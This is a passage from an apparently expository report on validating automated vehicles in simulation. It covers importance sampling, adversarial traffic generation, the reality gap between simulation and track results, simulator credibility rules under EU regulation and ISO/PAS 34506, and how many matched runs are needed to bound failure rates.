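Engineers can put anything from an equation to a whole car into the simulated scene. In model-in-the-loop testing, they connect a mathematical model of one function, such as the braking controller, to a model of the vehicle. This exposes design errors cheaply, often before anyone has written the final code. In software-in-the-loop testing, they run the actual code on ordinary computers, which suits large test campaigns because a company can rent thousands of these computers.

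Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the code on the computer that will be installed in the car and feeds it simulated signals in real time. Suppose this computer becomes overloaded in dense traffic and processes each camera image 0.2 seconds late. At 50 km/h the taxi travels 2.8 metres in that time, more than the margin in the two-metre criterion. A test on a fast server would not reveal the delay. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a complete car drives on a track or a test bench while a computer adds virtual traffic, so the car's real brakes and tyres are tested in simulated traffic situations.

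A racing team's test system shows how much adaptation even the software stage needs. In *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting*, Lambertini, Pini and colleagues (2025) connected their car's full driving software to a detailed vehicle model and ran it on a workstation at up to three times real-time speed. A scenario file sends commands to the car at chosen points on the track, and a separate module can inject faults by delaying a message, adding a constant offset or random noise, or making a value stick. When a run ends, other programs extract the logs, apply the tests and write a report.

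The team could only start a run at racing speed, however, by feeding the software the car's true position for the first three seconds and ignoring all error messages during that time. The simulator also could not reproduce cameras or lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance, so the tests could reveal a bad overtaking decision but not a failure to detect the other car. An auditor who reads that a test campaign ran "the full software" should ask about such exceptions.

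The Commission's regulation lists hardware-in-the-loop testing as a suitable way to validate a system. It also allows simulation for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or a road, but not as a substitute for the physical tests it requires.

### Scoring the runs and reporting coverage

The criterion for scoring a simulation can change along with the software being tested. Kusano and colleagues describe a new software release that slowed down in situations where the old one would have passed. It had more simulated collisions than the old release but still met the criterion, which was a comparison with NIEON. As Waymo explains, NIEON follows the system's own driving up to the moment of conflict, so the new release also changed when NIEON began to react. A report should give the absolute number of collisions as well as the comparison, because the comparison alone would hide the increase.

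Coverage figures also depend on what the developer counts. Suppose an ODD has five kinds of weather, four kinds of light and six kinds of road user. Six well-chosen runs can include all 15 values, so the developer could report 100% coverage. But six runs can include at most 18 of the 74 possible pairs, such as rain with darkness or darkness with a cyclist. Covering all the pairs takes at least 30 runs, and covering every combination of weather, light and road user takes 120. The regulation suggests that authorities set minimum coverage thresholds, but these would mean little unless the authorities also specify whether they apply to single values or to combinations.

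### Putting the system into fatal crashes

Records of fatal crashes are one source of the rare and severe events that matter most. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, collected all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Waymo's driverless taxis already operated in part of the city. Usable records existed for 92 of the crashes, but the road in one of them had since changed too much to simulate. The researchers then removed roles that a Waymo car could not take, such as motorcyclists and pedestrians, as well as places without a suitable map and roads with speed limits above 45 mph, which left 72 crashes and 91 roles. Of these roles, 52 were initiators, who made the unexpected move that started the crash, and 39 were responders, who had to react to someone else's move.

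An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing that Waymo would use them. A car that keeps to the speed limit reaches the junction later than one that was speeding, so if the researchers had only replaced the human driver with their system, the two vehicles might never have met. They therefore worked out how the Waymo car would drive if the other vehicle were absent, then shifted its timing so that the two paths would cross. Each run started with the other vehicle still out of sensor range, and the other driver took no evasive action. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

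| Role given to Waymo's system | Simulated | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle ran into the Waymo car from behind. In the four milder ones, the estimated risk of serious injury fell by a factor of 1.3 to 15. The system avoided 32 crashes as responder, 20 of them without hard braking or sharp steering.

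The responder results are more informative, because many initiators had run a red light, turned across oncoming traffic or drifted out of their lane, and a system that obeys traffic lights and stays in its lane will not start those crashes. Even as a statistical result, 52 clean runs would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6% by the 3/*n* rule. The simulated scenes were also simpler than the real ones. All the recorded road surfaces were dry, most of the surrounding traffic was missing, and the simulated sensors always performed at their average level. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that some collisions were avoided by small margins, so slightly different conditions could have changed the outcome.

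They also accept a deeper limit, which is that human crashes show how humans fail, while an automated system may cause crashes in ways no human would. The study estimates what the system would do in a dangerous situation but not how often the fleet would encounter one, so it does not tell a regulator how often the system will fail per drive or per mile.

### Estimating a failure rate of one in a million

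Suppose that a hazardous cut-in occurs once in 100,000 drives and that the taxi fails the criterion in 10% of them. If it never fails otherwise, its failure rate is one in a million drives. The obvious way to measure this is to simulate drives exactly as they occur on the road and count the failures:

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *p̂* is the estimated failure rate, *n* is the number of drives, *x*ᵢ describes everything that happens in drive *i*, and *I* is 1 if the drive fails and 0 if it does not. When failures are rare, the relative error of this estimate (its standard error divided by the true rate *p*) is about 1/√(*np*). A relative error of 10% requires an *np* of 100, which means about 100 failures. If one drive in a million fails, that takes about 100 million drives.

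Importance sampling makes the dangerous drives more common and then corrects for having done so. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a drive on the road and *q*(*x*) its probability in the simulator. Each failure counts in proportion to how much rarer it is on the road:

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

If the simulator produces a hazardous cut-in once in 100 drives instead of once in 100,000, each failure gets a weight of 1/1,000. A campaign of 100,000 drives will include about 1,000 hazardous cut-ins and 100 failures. The estimate is 100 × 1/1,000 ÷ 100,000, which is again one in a million. The relative error is still 10%, with 1,000 times fewer drives.

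| Hazardous cut-ins in the simulator | Weight of each failure | Drives needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000, as on the road | 1 | 100 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1/1,000 | 100,000 |
| Every drive | 1/100,000 | 900 |

The last row, which looks best, is safe to rely on only if the taxi never fails in an ordinary drive. The weighted estimate is unbiased (correct on average over many repetitions) only if *q*(*x*) is above zero for every drive that can occur and end in failure. A simulator that produces only hazardous cut-ins breaks this condition for every other drive that can end in failure.

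Even a campaign that meets the condition can give a misleading estimate. If the taxi also fails in one ordinary drive in a million, for a reason nobody suspects, the true rate is two in a million. Of the 100,000 accelerated drives, 99,000 are ordinary, and the chance that none of them fails is about 90%. About nine campaigns in ten would give an estimate of about one in a million, half the true rate. The tenth would include an ordinary failure with a weight of about 1 and give an estimate of roughly eleven in a million. The average over many campaigns is right, but a developer runs only one and will usually get the low estimate.

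The frequency of hazardous cut-ins has to be measured on the road, because more simulation does not improve the estimate. If they are assumed to occur once in 100,000 drives but occur three times, the actual failure rate is three times the estimated rate. Measuring a frequency of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 100 recorded examples, or 10 million recorded drives. These can be human drives, which are much easier to collect than automated ones, but other motorists may behave differently around a taxi with no driver.

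### Training traffic to be dangerous

In real traffic, a tester can't simply increase the number of cut-ins, because a dangerous situation may depend on many small choices by several drivers. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make those choices. The surrounding cars drive normally most of the time, following patterns from recorded human traffic. At selected moments, the network makes one of them do something dangerous with a known probability, so that the program can later calculate how much weight to give the result.

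The network learns by trial and reward (reinforcement learning). Almost every moment in traffic is uneventful, so the few useful examples get lost among the rest. The researchers therefore removed the moments with no appreciable danger of a crash in the next second or so and joined up the remainder. They tested this on a simpler task, in which a network only had to cause crashes. Removing the uneventful moments cut 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned the task, whereas it made no progress when trained on all the data.

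The basic experiment used drives of 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. The system under test crashed about once in 6.3 million drives in natural simulated traffic and about once in 310 in the trained traffic. After weighting, the crash rates and the mix of crash types agreed within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence required 190 million drives in natural traffic and an average of 91,000 in trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. About 9,000 drives would have been enough if every crash had carried the same weight, but the weights differed, and a few heavily weighted crashes can change the estimate considerably.

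In one failed variant, the researchers collected training data with the same policy that they were training. The resulting test environment underestimated the crash rate, even though crashes became much more frequent during training, which looked like progress. Crashes that the network has learned to cause can crowd out the ones it has not, much like the unsuspected ordinary failures in the taxi example. The researchers could detect the underestimate because they had also run the natural traffic 234 million times. A developer who uses the method to avoid that many runs can't make this comparison, except in small test problems.

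Feng and colleagues also ran vehicle-in-the-loop tests, in which a real car, a Lincoln running the Autoware driving system, drove on two tracks in Michigan with virtual traffic around it. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in natural traffic. These gains apply to the traffic and roads they modelled. They say their study deals mainly with two layers of a six-layer scheme for describing scenarios, the moving objects and the road geometry. It largely leaves out the other four, which include weather and temporary changes such as roadworks.

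### Failures from generative simulators

Much current work replaces hand-built scenes with generative world models. These are neural networks, trained on recorded driving, that generate what happens next in a scene in response to the vehicle's actions, often as camera images. A tester can request "night rain with a hidden pedestrian" without programming it. Testers can therefore produce a nearly unlimited number of dangerous-looking events, but it is hard to decide which of them count as evidence.

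*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording separately what the tester requested, what the simulator produced, and what remains after invalid events and duplicates are removed. If the tester requests a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and the simulator produces a daytime scene with only cars, the run does not count towards coverage of rainy nights. If the vehicle makes an emergency stop because two pieces of the simulated map do not connect, the stop is treated as a simulator artefact, not a failure of the driving system.

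They applied the accounts to 1,219 events from the logs of TeraSim, a traffic simulator designed to produce unsafe situations. Of these, 230 were valid failures, 299 were valid dangerous events without a confirmed failure, and 690, or 57%, were artefacts. The number of valid failures equals the number of collisions in the logs, so the artefacts were apparently all among the 989 cases of hard braking. A developer who counted every event as a failure would have reported more than five times the valid number.

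The method then selects a limited number of events for the test report. A selection of 100 events chosen only for the widest coverage contained 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts. WM-Cov's selection had 99 valid failures, no artefacts and nearly the same coverage. Its selection rule penalises events already labelled as artefacts, so the absence of artefacts is unsurprising and the result depends on the labels being correct. In a check of 141 events, the labels agreed in only 41% of cases. The disagreements were mostly over what counts as a duplicate, and the identification of artefacts was perfect. Duplicates matter when a developer wants to know how many different faults the system has, but a failure rate still counts each repetition, with its proper weight.

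Because TeraSim's logs did not come from a neural world model, Cui and colleagues also used DriveArena, which combines a traffic manager with a network that generates the sensor images. Of 360 requested runs, 304 were complete and 56 were partial. The complete runs included 174 of the 180 planned for five seconds, but only 130 of the 180 planned for 7.5 seconds. In one group of the longer runs, the driving software never responded, so those runs provide no evidence of how safely it drives. The researchers counted completed requests but did not measure failures, so it remains unknown what share of failures in a neural world model are artefacts.

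A simulated event can also be physically possible and still be poor evidence. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) finds that drivers in real crashes brake harder as the collision approaches, while the other cars in two earlier generators, LD-scene and Strive, mostly accelerated into the conflict. A taxi that fails to avoid a driver who speeds up towards it may have done nothing wrong, and tuning the taxi against such drivers may make it worse with real ones. The paper's own generator, CrashSim, reproduces the braking.

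A count of valid failures does not give a failure rate by itself. To estimate the rate with importance sampling, developers also need the probability of each event both on the road and in the simulator. Until they can calculate those probabilities for generated scenes, world models are better suited to finding faults than to measuring how often they will occur.

### Hazards that nobody put in

All these methods draw from a space of scenarios that somebody defined, and this leads to the main objection to simulation as evidence of safety. Let *c* be the share of real drives that fall within the space, *r* the failure rate there and *u* the failure rate in all other drives. Then

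total failure rate = *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *u*.

Suppose a campaign estimates *r* at one in a million and the space includes 99.99% of all drives. If the taxi fails in 1% of the remaining drives, its total failure rate is twice the estimate, and if it fails in 10% of them, the total is eleven times the estimate. More runs make the estimate of *r* more precise but don't affect *c* or *u*. Importance sampling doesn't help either, because it never produces a drive that has zero probability in the model of the road. Menzel and colleagues believe that a complete set of requirements for highly automated vehicles is impossible, which suggests that *c* will never reach 100%.

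Simulation is still useful despite this objection. If the simulator is accurate, *c* × *r* is a lower bound on the total failure rate, so a bad result is enough to reject a system, but approval requires more evidence than a good result. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion, that neither simulation nor driving alone can provide enough information for a confident decision.

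One reply is to let a computer search for failures that people did not think of. In adaptive stress testing, which Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied to autonomous vehicles in 2018, a learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as a pedestrian's steps or the noise in a sensor. It gets a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for using improbable disturbances, so it looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. It may find that a pedestrian's badly timed hesitation and a slightly wrong distance reading together cause a collision that neither would cause alone.

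The search finds new combinations of the actions its designers gave it. The crash-causing network that Feng and colleagues trained on their simpler task uses a similar method. Every tenth of a second, it chose a left lane change, a right lane change or one of 31 levels of acceleration for each of the eight nearest cars. In one case, it made three cars box in the test vehicle and cause a crash, a scenario few engineers would have written down. It could not have dropped a ladder on the road, because it could only control cars. A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists, and finding the most likely failure doesn't give the total failure rate.

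New scenario elements have to come from outside the simulator, and road data are the obvious source. Waymo has tested supervised cars on public roads and simulated what would have happened if the human operator had not taken control. Kusano and colleagues reviewed the collisions in these simulations to check whether their 13,000 scenarios included the problems the cars met on the road.

Road data can even give a rough idea of how much is still missing. According to a statistical rule developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the next drive will bring a new kind of event is about *N*₁/*N*, where *N* is the number of drives so far and *N*₁ is the number of kinds of event seen exactly once. If 40 kinds of event were each seen once in a million drives, about 40 of the next million should bring something new. If the taxi fails in a tenth of those, they add four failures per million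 drives, four times the simulated rate in the earlier example. The estimate depends on how finely the analyst divides events into kinds, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new ones will be. It also leaves out events that were never recorded. If the taxi's sensors miss a ladder and the wheels pass on either side of it, the log shows an uneventful drive. A driverless fleet no longer has human operators on board who might have noticed the ladder.

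The developer can also shrink the ODD until the scenarios fit it better. A taxi that does not operate in snow needs no snow scenarios, and Scanlon and colleagues could leave out roads with limits above 45 mph because Waymo's driverless service did not use them. This is the most dependable reply to hazards that come with a particular place or type of weather, though it reduces the service. It works only if the taxi can detect when it is about to leave its ODD, since fog can thicken mid-journey and a burst water main can flood a street. The Commission's regulation therefore has authorities check critical scenarios at the boundaries of the ODD, and a developer can simulate these as well. But many hazards are not tied to a particular place or type of weather. To rule out a mattress falling off a lorry, for example, the ODD would have to exclude every street that lorries use.

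## When a simulator's results count as evidence

A simulation campaign will give the wrong failure rate if the simulated brakes are better than the real ones, however well it covers the ODD. Simulator credibility is the degree to which someone has shown a simulator to be accurate enough for a stated use. The use matters because a simulator accurate enough to compare two routes through a junction may be too crude to show whether a taxi stops two metres short of a pedestrian.

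### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Verification checks that a program correctly implements its mathematical model. Suppose the taxi in the model brakes at a constant 8 m/s². From 50 km/h it should stop in *v*²/(2 × 8), or 12.1 metres. A simple simulator that moves the taxi forward in steps of 0.1 seconds, using its speed at the start of each step, gets 12.8 metres because it ignores the slowing within each step. With steps half as long it gets 12.4 metres, which halves the error. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), non-binding guidance from the European Commission's research service, recommends both comparing the program with a known exact solution and checking that the error shrinks at the expected rate as the steps get shorter. If the error doesn't shrink at that rate, the program probably has a bug.

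Validation compares the simulator with reality for the intended use. Suppose the real taxi stops in 12.7 metres on a test track because its brakes reach only 7.6 m/s². The crude simulator with 0.1-second steps is within 10 centimetres of that and passes, but only because its step error and its overestimated braking happen to cancel at this speed. At 100 km/h, the simulated taxi would stop more than a metre shorter than the real one. Verification would have revealed the step error, and once that was fixed, the track test would have revealed the overestimated braking.

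Uncertainty analysis estimates how wrong a result could be when the inputs are not known exactly. If the taxi's braking varies between 7 and 8.2 m/s² with the tyres, the load and the temperature, its stopping distance varies between 11.8 and 13.8 metres. When many inputs are uncertain, engineers draw random values for all of them and run the simulation many times. Part of the spread in the results is chance variation that no measurement can remove (aleatory uncertainty), and the rest comes from gaps in knowledge that measurement can reduce (epistemic uncertainty), for example about brakes untested when hot. If the real taxi may need a metre more to stop than the simulated one, it should have to stay three metres clear in simulation to satisfy a two-metre criterion.

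A validation result also depends on how engineers measure agreement. One common measure is the root mean square error,

RMSE = √[(1/*N*) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)²],

where *s*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ are the simulated and real values at moment *i* and *N* is the number of moments. Suppose the simulated brakes come on 0.1 seconds before the real ones, and both reach 8 m/s². The two decelerations differ only for a tenth of a second at each end of the stop, so the RMSE over a ten-second recording is about 1.1 m/s². Yet the largest single error is 8 m/s², and the real taxi travels 1.4 metres further. Ciuffo and colleagues list the largest error as an alternative measure, and here it is the more useful one.

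They also describe statistical tests for when simulation or track results vary slightly between runs. These tests assume the simulator is accurate and look for evidence against it. Three track runs provide so little evidence that even a poor simulator will usually pass. The t-test compares only averages, so it can miss a simulator that has the right average gap but too few dangerously small gaps. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions, but with 300 track runs a simulator can pass even if the two cumulative curves differ by nearly eight percentage points. The test could therefore easily miss a simulator that is wrong on one run in twenty.

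### False confidence and false alarms

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways the reality gap can mislead a tester. The simulator can create false confidence by hiding failures that the real system would have. It can also create false alarms by producing failures that the real system would not have, so engineers spend their time on faults in the simulator instead of faults in the taxi.

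A made-up example shows why an auditor needs to count them separately. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests both in simulation and on a track:

| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 20 | 10 (false alarms) |
| Passes in simulation | 10 (false confidence) | 960 |

Both methods give a failure rate of 3%, and they agree on 98% of tests. But the simulator missed a third of the real failures, and a third of the failures it reported were not real. If the developer fixes everything that failed in simulation, the simulated failure rate drops to zero, but the real one drops only to 1%.

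Log replay can produce many false alarms because the recorded road users do not react to the vehicle being tested. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how many. Their simulator turns recorded drives into three-dimensional scenes and generates camera images and lidar readings from wherever the tested vehicle goes. They ran four published driving models in 656 pairs of simulated drives. In one drive of each pair, the surrounding vehicles repeated the recording. In the other drive, they started from the same states on the same routes but braked when something blocked their way. The researchers counted a collision as the driving model's fault unless its vehicle was standing still or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

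| Drives with a collision, out of 656 | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model at fault | 113 | 139 |
| Driving model not at fault | 195 | 9 |

Of the 195 collisions in log replay that were not the model's fault, 98% were rear-end, and only 6% followed braking harder than 4 m/s². Typically, the tested vehicle drove slightly slower than the car in the original recording, and the recorded car behind it kept going and hit it. A developer who only counted collisions would have blamed the driving model for all of these.

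The data do not establish the abstract's further conclusion that log replay under-counts the collisions that the tested vehicle causes. The rise from 113 to 139 is not statistically significant, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 10. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not tested whether their reactive traffic behaves like real traffic. If its drivers brake more reliably than real ones, the nine remaining collisions are too few, and reactive traffic replaces the false alarms of log replay with some false confidence.

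The simulated images are another source of error because they get worse as the vehicle moves away from the recorded path. Li and colleagues therefore mark each moment of a drive as trusted or not. For UniAD, one of the four models, a moment is trusted if the vehicle is less than 3 metres to the side of the recorded path and its heading is within 10 degrees of the recorded one. Within that distance, UniAD detects other road users at least 94% as well as it does in simulated images from the recorded path. Of the 139 collisions in reactive traffic in which the model's vehicle was at fault, 64% happened at a trusted moment. The other 36% could have been caused by the driving model or by the images.

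Even the trusted moments call for some caution, because the comparison is between simulated images. UniAD's detection score was 0.380 on real images and 0.265 on simulated ones from the recorded path, about 30% lower. A collision at a trusted moment may therefore have happened because UniAD failed to detect a car that it would have detected in reality. The researchers did not measure a limit for two of the four models and used UniAD's instead.

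### What researchers have compared with reality

Lambertenghi and colleagues searched the peer-reviewed literature since 2018 for work on the reality gap in driving tests and selected 235 of 4,195 publications. About three quarters of the studies try to reduce the gap, for example by making simulated images look more like photographs. Only 56 measure the gap without trying to reduce it. Nearly all (94%) report some kind of evaluation, but what they evaluated makes that figure less reassuring.

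| What the study measured | Studies, out of 235 |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or detection of objects | 107 |
| The path, speed or other behaviour of the driving system | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |
| Pass/fail or disengagement rates (part of the row above) | 8 |

Before relying on a simulated pass, an auditor needs to know how often a system that passes a test in simulation would also pass it on the road. The eight studies in the last row come closest to measuring this.

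Only 61 studies, about a quarter, measured quantities from more than one of the first four rows. Only these studies could in principle connect a cause with its effect, for instance by showing that a badly simulated camera image makes the system miss a pedestrian and fail the test. But Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that measuring several things does not establish such a link. A study can report that its images are 10% less sharp than real ones and that its collision rate is too low without showing that the two are related.

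To show a causal link, a researcher has to change one part of the simulator at a time and see which verdicts change. When Li and colleagues removed the program that repairs images rendered away from the recorded path, the collision result changed in 10% of UniAD's drives and 15% of those by another model, TransFuser. A cruder model of the road surface changed no more results than repeating the runs did. An engineer with a limited budget would therefore work on the images first. The experiment doesn't show which version is closer to reality, since no physical car took part.

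In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues compared a small-scale physical car with its digital twin, a simulated copy of the same car. Lambertenghi and colleagues, whose team includes Stocco, cite this comparison as evidence that failures found in simulation transfer only partially to the physical vehicle. So a simulator can produce false alarms even when it models one particular car. But tests on a small car in a laboratory do not establish how well results transfer to a full-size taxi. Fremont and colleagues specified scenarios in simulation, re-ran matching ones with a full-size vehicle, and compared the paths and collisions.

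The survey covers only published research in English and excludes industrial reports, so companies may have better evidence than it suggests. An auditor can't count that evidence until the companies show it.

### The European credibility assessment

Part 4 of Annex III to the European Commission's 2022 regulation sets out how a manufacturer must justify its simulator before using the results for approval. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of the regulation in March 2026 but left this one alone. The assessment examines five properties, and an auditor who skipped any of them could accept a bad result:

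| Property | Question | What an auditor might otherwise miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulator do, and what are the risks of using it? | It has no model of rain on a lidar sensor, so every rainy run is really a dry one |
| Accuracy | How well does it reproduce real data? | Its brakes are better than the taxi's |
| Correctness | Are its data and algorithms sound and robust? | Its time steps are too long |
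| Usability | What training and experience do its users need? | An operator counts runs that crashed halfway as passes |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit the ODD and the assessment? | Engineers validated it on motorways and now use it for city streets |

The result is an envelope, meaning the limited range of conditions in which the manufacturer may use the simulator as evidence.

Much of the assessment concerns records. The manufacturer must store every version of the simulator that produced data for approval, and must be able to trace each output to its version and settings. If someone discovers a year after approval that version 4.2 overestimated the grip of wet roads, the auditor can then identify the runs that used that version and have the company repeat them. If the runs can't be traced, the whole campaign is in doubt. And if the company has overwritten the old version, nobody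 can find out how much the error changed the results.

The manufacturer must also document the real data behind the simulator, including how it calibrated the models by adjusting their parameters to fit measurements. Ciuffo and colleagues add that validation should use different scenarios from calibration, since a model will agree with the data used to fit it. An auditor also needs to know how precise the measurements were. A company that located its test car to within half a metre can't claim that its simulator is accurate to within 20 centimetres.

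Many simulators use random numbers for sensor noise or for the decisions of other drivers. For these simulators, the regulation also requires the manufacturer to describe how much the results vary and to make deterministic re-execution possible, so that anyone can repeat a particular run exactly. Programmers usually do this by storing the seed, the number from which the program generates all its random numbers. If run 48,212 ended in a collision, the auditor can replay it from its seed and find out whether the taxi or the simulator caused the collision.

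The auditor also needs results from different seeds, because repeating one seed does not show how often the collision happens. If a scenario ends in a collision for three seeds in 100, a developer who tries only one will probably report a pass. Even a stored seed may not reproduce a run if parallel programs exchange messages in a slightly different order each time. Li and colleagues found that repeating their runs changed the collision result in 5% of UniAD's drives and 6% of TransFuser's. An auditor who reran such a test and got a different verdict would not know whether the developer had altered something.

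All this goes into a simulation handbook, which the manufacturer must keep up to date for as long as it uses the simulator. The approval authority assesses the handbook and may, but need not, run its own physical tests. One sentence about staff expertise is so awkwardly worded that it could mean either that the authority must not overrule the manufacturer's opinion of its own engineers or that the authority must not rely on that opinion.

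The regulation sets no numerical standard of accuracy. The manufacturer chooses the measures and validation scenarios, and has to justify the error it considers acceptable. Ciuffo and colleagues explain that simulators vary too much for one set of thresholds, and that validation covers too little and depends on real data that are hard to obtain. The assessment therefore also considers management, expertise and documentation. These checks are reasonable, but a well-documented simulator can still be wrong, and the auditor has to judge each manufacturer's tolerance against the criterion in question.

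For an overall judgement, Ciuffo and colleagues suggest scales such as the one NASA developed after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which grades aspects of a simulation from 0 to 4. A simulation gets a 4 for validation only if all its outputs agree with the real system over that system's full range of operation. Another scale gives its lowest grade to models that only fit data without representing the physics, because nobody can trust them beyond the range of those data. The neural world models in the previous section would presumably score badly on this second scale, however realistic their images look. Such grades help an auditor find weak points, but the auditor cannot convert a 3 into a probability that a simulated pass is wrong.

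### A standard for qualifying simulators

On 7 October 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying the virtual test environments in which developers evaluate automated driving systems. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes it as the first international standard of its kind. The scheme has three levels of qualification:

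- the performance of the simulation environment
- the process by which its makers developed it
- the way in which people use it

These correspond roughly to separate things that can go wrong. A simulator may match the track today but come from a company that changes it every week without testing. An accurate, well-maintained simulator may still give a worthless result if a tester runs it at speeds nobody validated it for. A common scheme should also make it easier to compare evidence from different manufacturers, which is difficult if each uses its own format.

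The standard's scope is narrower than the news report's title suggests. According to its catalogue entry (ISO, 2026), it covers open-loop and closed-loop test environments, but not the driving system's performance or the validation of individual models, such as those of a sensor or the vehicle's dynamics. A manufacturer with a qualified simulator still has to show that its lidar model works in fog and that its taxi passes the test. The qualification can support the evidence for approval under the new UN regulation on automated driving, but doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. Wayve, a British developer that contributed to the standard, told Highways News that it hopes the standard will be extended to the latest simulation methods.

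UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a June 2026 proposal to amend a draft global technical regulation, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. The limitations are arguably the most useful part for an auditor, because they show which runs to disregard.

### Three hundred matched runs and one failure in a million

The European regulation requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator will perform the same way outside them. No finite number of tests can prove this, and the difficulty is greatest when the criterion concerns very rare failures.

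Suppose a company stages 300 scenarios on a track, repeats each in its simulator, and gets the same verdict every time. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of disagreement could still be 1%. Let *f* be the failure rate in simulation, and *d* the share of all tests that pass in simulation but fail in reality. Then

real failure rate ≤ *f* + *d*.

Even if the taxi never fails in simulation, these 300 runs are consistent with a real failure rate of 1%, which is 10,000 times too high if the criterion is one failure in a million. Reducing the bound on *d* to one in a million would take three million matched runs without a disagreement. At ten minutes each, 300 runs take 50 hours and three million take 57 years. That many track runs would be enough to test the taxi against the criterion without the simulator.

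The usual reply is that the simulator does not have to be right about everything. It only has to be accurate in hazardous scenarios, and road data can supply the frequency of those. The example from the previous section, in which a hazardous cut-in occurs once in 100,000 drives and the taxi fails in 10% of them, shows how much this helps. If all 300 matched runs are hazardous cut-ins, then *d* is at most 1% within that group, and the failure rate from such cut-ins is at most

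(0.10 + 0.01)/100,000 = 1.1 per million drives.

The simulator's estimate was 1.0 per million, so the possible error has shrunk from 10,000 times the criterion to a tenth of it. In general, the error that could go unnoticed is the frequency of the scenarios multiplied by 3/*n*:

| Frequency of the scenarios | Possible unnoticed error after 300 matched runs | Matched runs needed to keep it below 1 in 10 million drives |
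|---|---|---|
| Every drive | 1 in 100 | 30 million |
| 1 drive in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 drive in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 300 |

The reply has the same structure as importance sampling, and it is right about a single rare hazard. Whether it works for a whole taxi service depends on several conditions that are hard to meet.

First, the 300 runs have to be a fair sample of hazardous cut-ins on the road. Track tests tend to take place in dry weather and daylight, with soft dummy cars. The European regulation requires cut-in tests with motorcycle and bicycle dummies only if suitable standard ones are available. Suppose half of all hazardous cut-ins happen in rain or darkness, and the track runs include none of these. If the simulator misses failures in 20% of them, the real failure rate is about double the estimate, or one in a million higher. Ciuffo and colleagues call it extrapolation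 when a simulator is used outside the range in which it has been compared with reality, and they ask manufacturers to state how much they rely on it. Good physical models make extrapolation less risky, but the 300 runs put no bound on the simulator's errors outside that range.

A car also faces many kinds of hazard. Fifty kinds, each as rare as the cut-in, would together occur in one drive in 2,000. Keeping the total unnoticed error below one in 10 million would then take 15,000 matched runs, or about 100 days of testing around the clock. That is expensive but not unreasonable, and a developer could reduce the cost by accepting a larger error. But some of the fifty would be hard to stage at all, such as a child running out from behind a parked lorry on an icy road.

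The number of matched runs that end in failure also matters. If the taxi fails in 30 of the 300 track runs and the simulator predicts all 30, it probably misses no more than about 10% of real failures. If the taxi fails in only three and the simulator predicts those, it could be missing more than 60%. If the taxi never fails, the runs can't show whether the simulator predicts failures, because a program that always printed "pass" would do equally well. Testers should therefore include some scenarios that are too hard for the taxi.

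The largest gap is in the other 99,999 drives. An unsuspected failure in one ordinary drive in a million, such as misreading a poster on the back of a bus, would double the total rate, as in the previous section's example. No realistic number of track runs would find it. Only a fleet in service makes enough ordinary drives. For example, 1,000 taxis each making 20 trips a day would complete three million trips in 150 days.

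So before release, the reply justifies only a claim about the failure rate in named hazards under conditions like those on the track. The developer has to present any broader claim as an assumption and specify which road data would disprove it.

Even the limited claim may not hold for a new version of the taxi's software. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a driving model called VAD completed an average of 42% of its route with the image repair program and 10% without it. The repair made little difference to the planned paths of GaussianFusion, a model that also uses lidar. Simulated images that are good enough for one driving system can therefore be useless for another. A new release that relies more on the cameras may respond to image flaws that the old one ignored. The company would then have to repeat at least some of its 300 matched runs before the simulator's results count as evidence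 again.

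## Records that let an event be reconstructed afterwards

Once the taxi is carrying passengers, an auditor has to work from whatever the vehicle recorded. Suppose the taxi is doing 50 km/h when a car doing 20 km/h cuts in 15 metres ahead. The taxi starts braking at 8 m/s² after 1.5 seconds, when 2.5 metres of the gap remain, and hits the car at a closing speed of about 20 km/h. The auditor can tell from the dents roughly how hard the vehicles collided, but not why the taxi took so long to brake.

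### What the audit trail must hold

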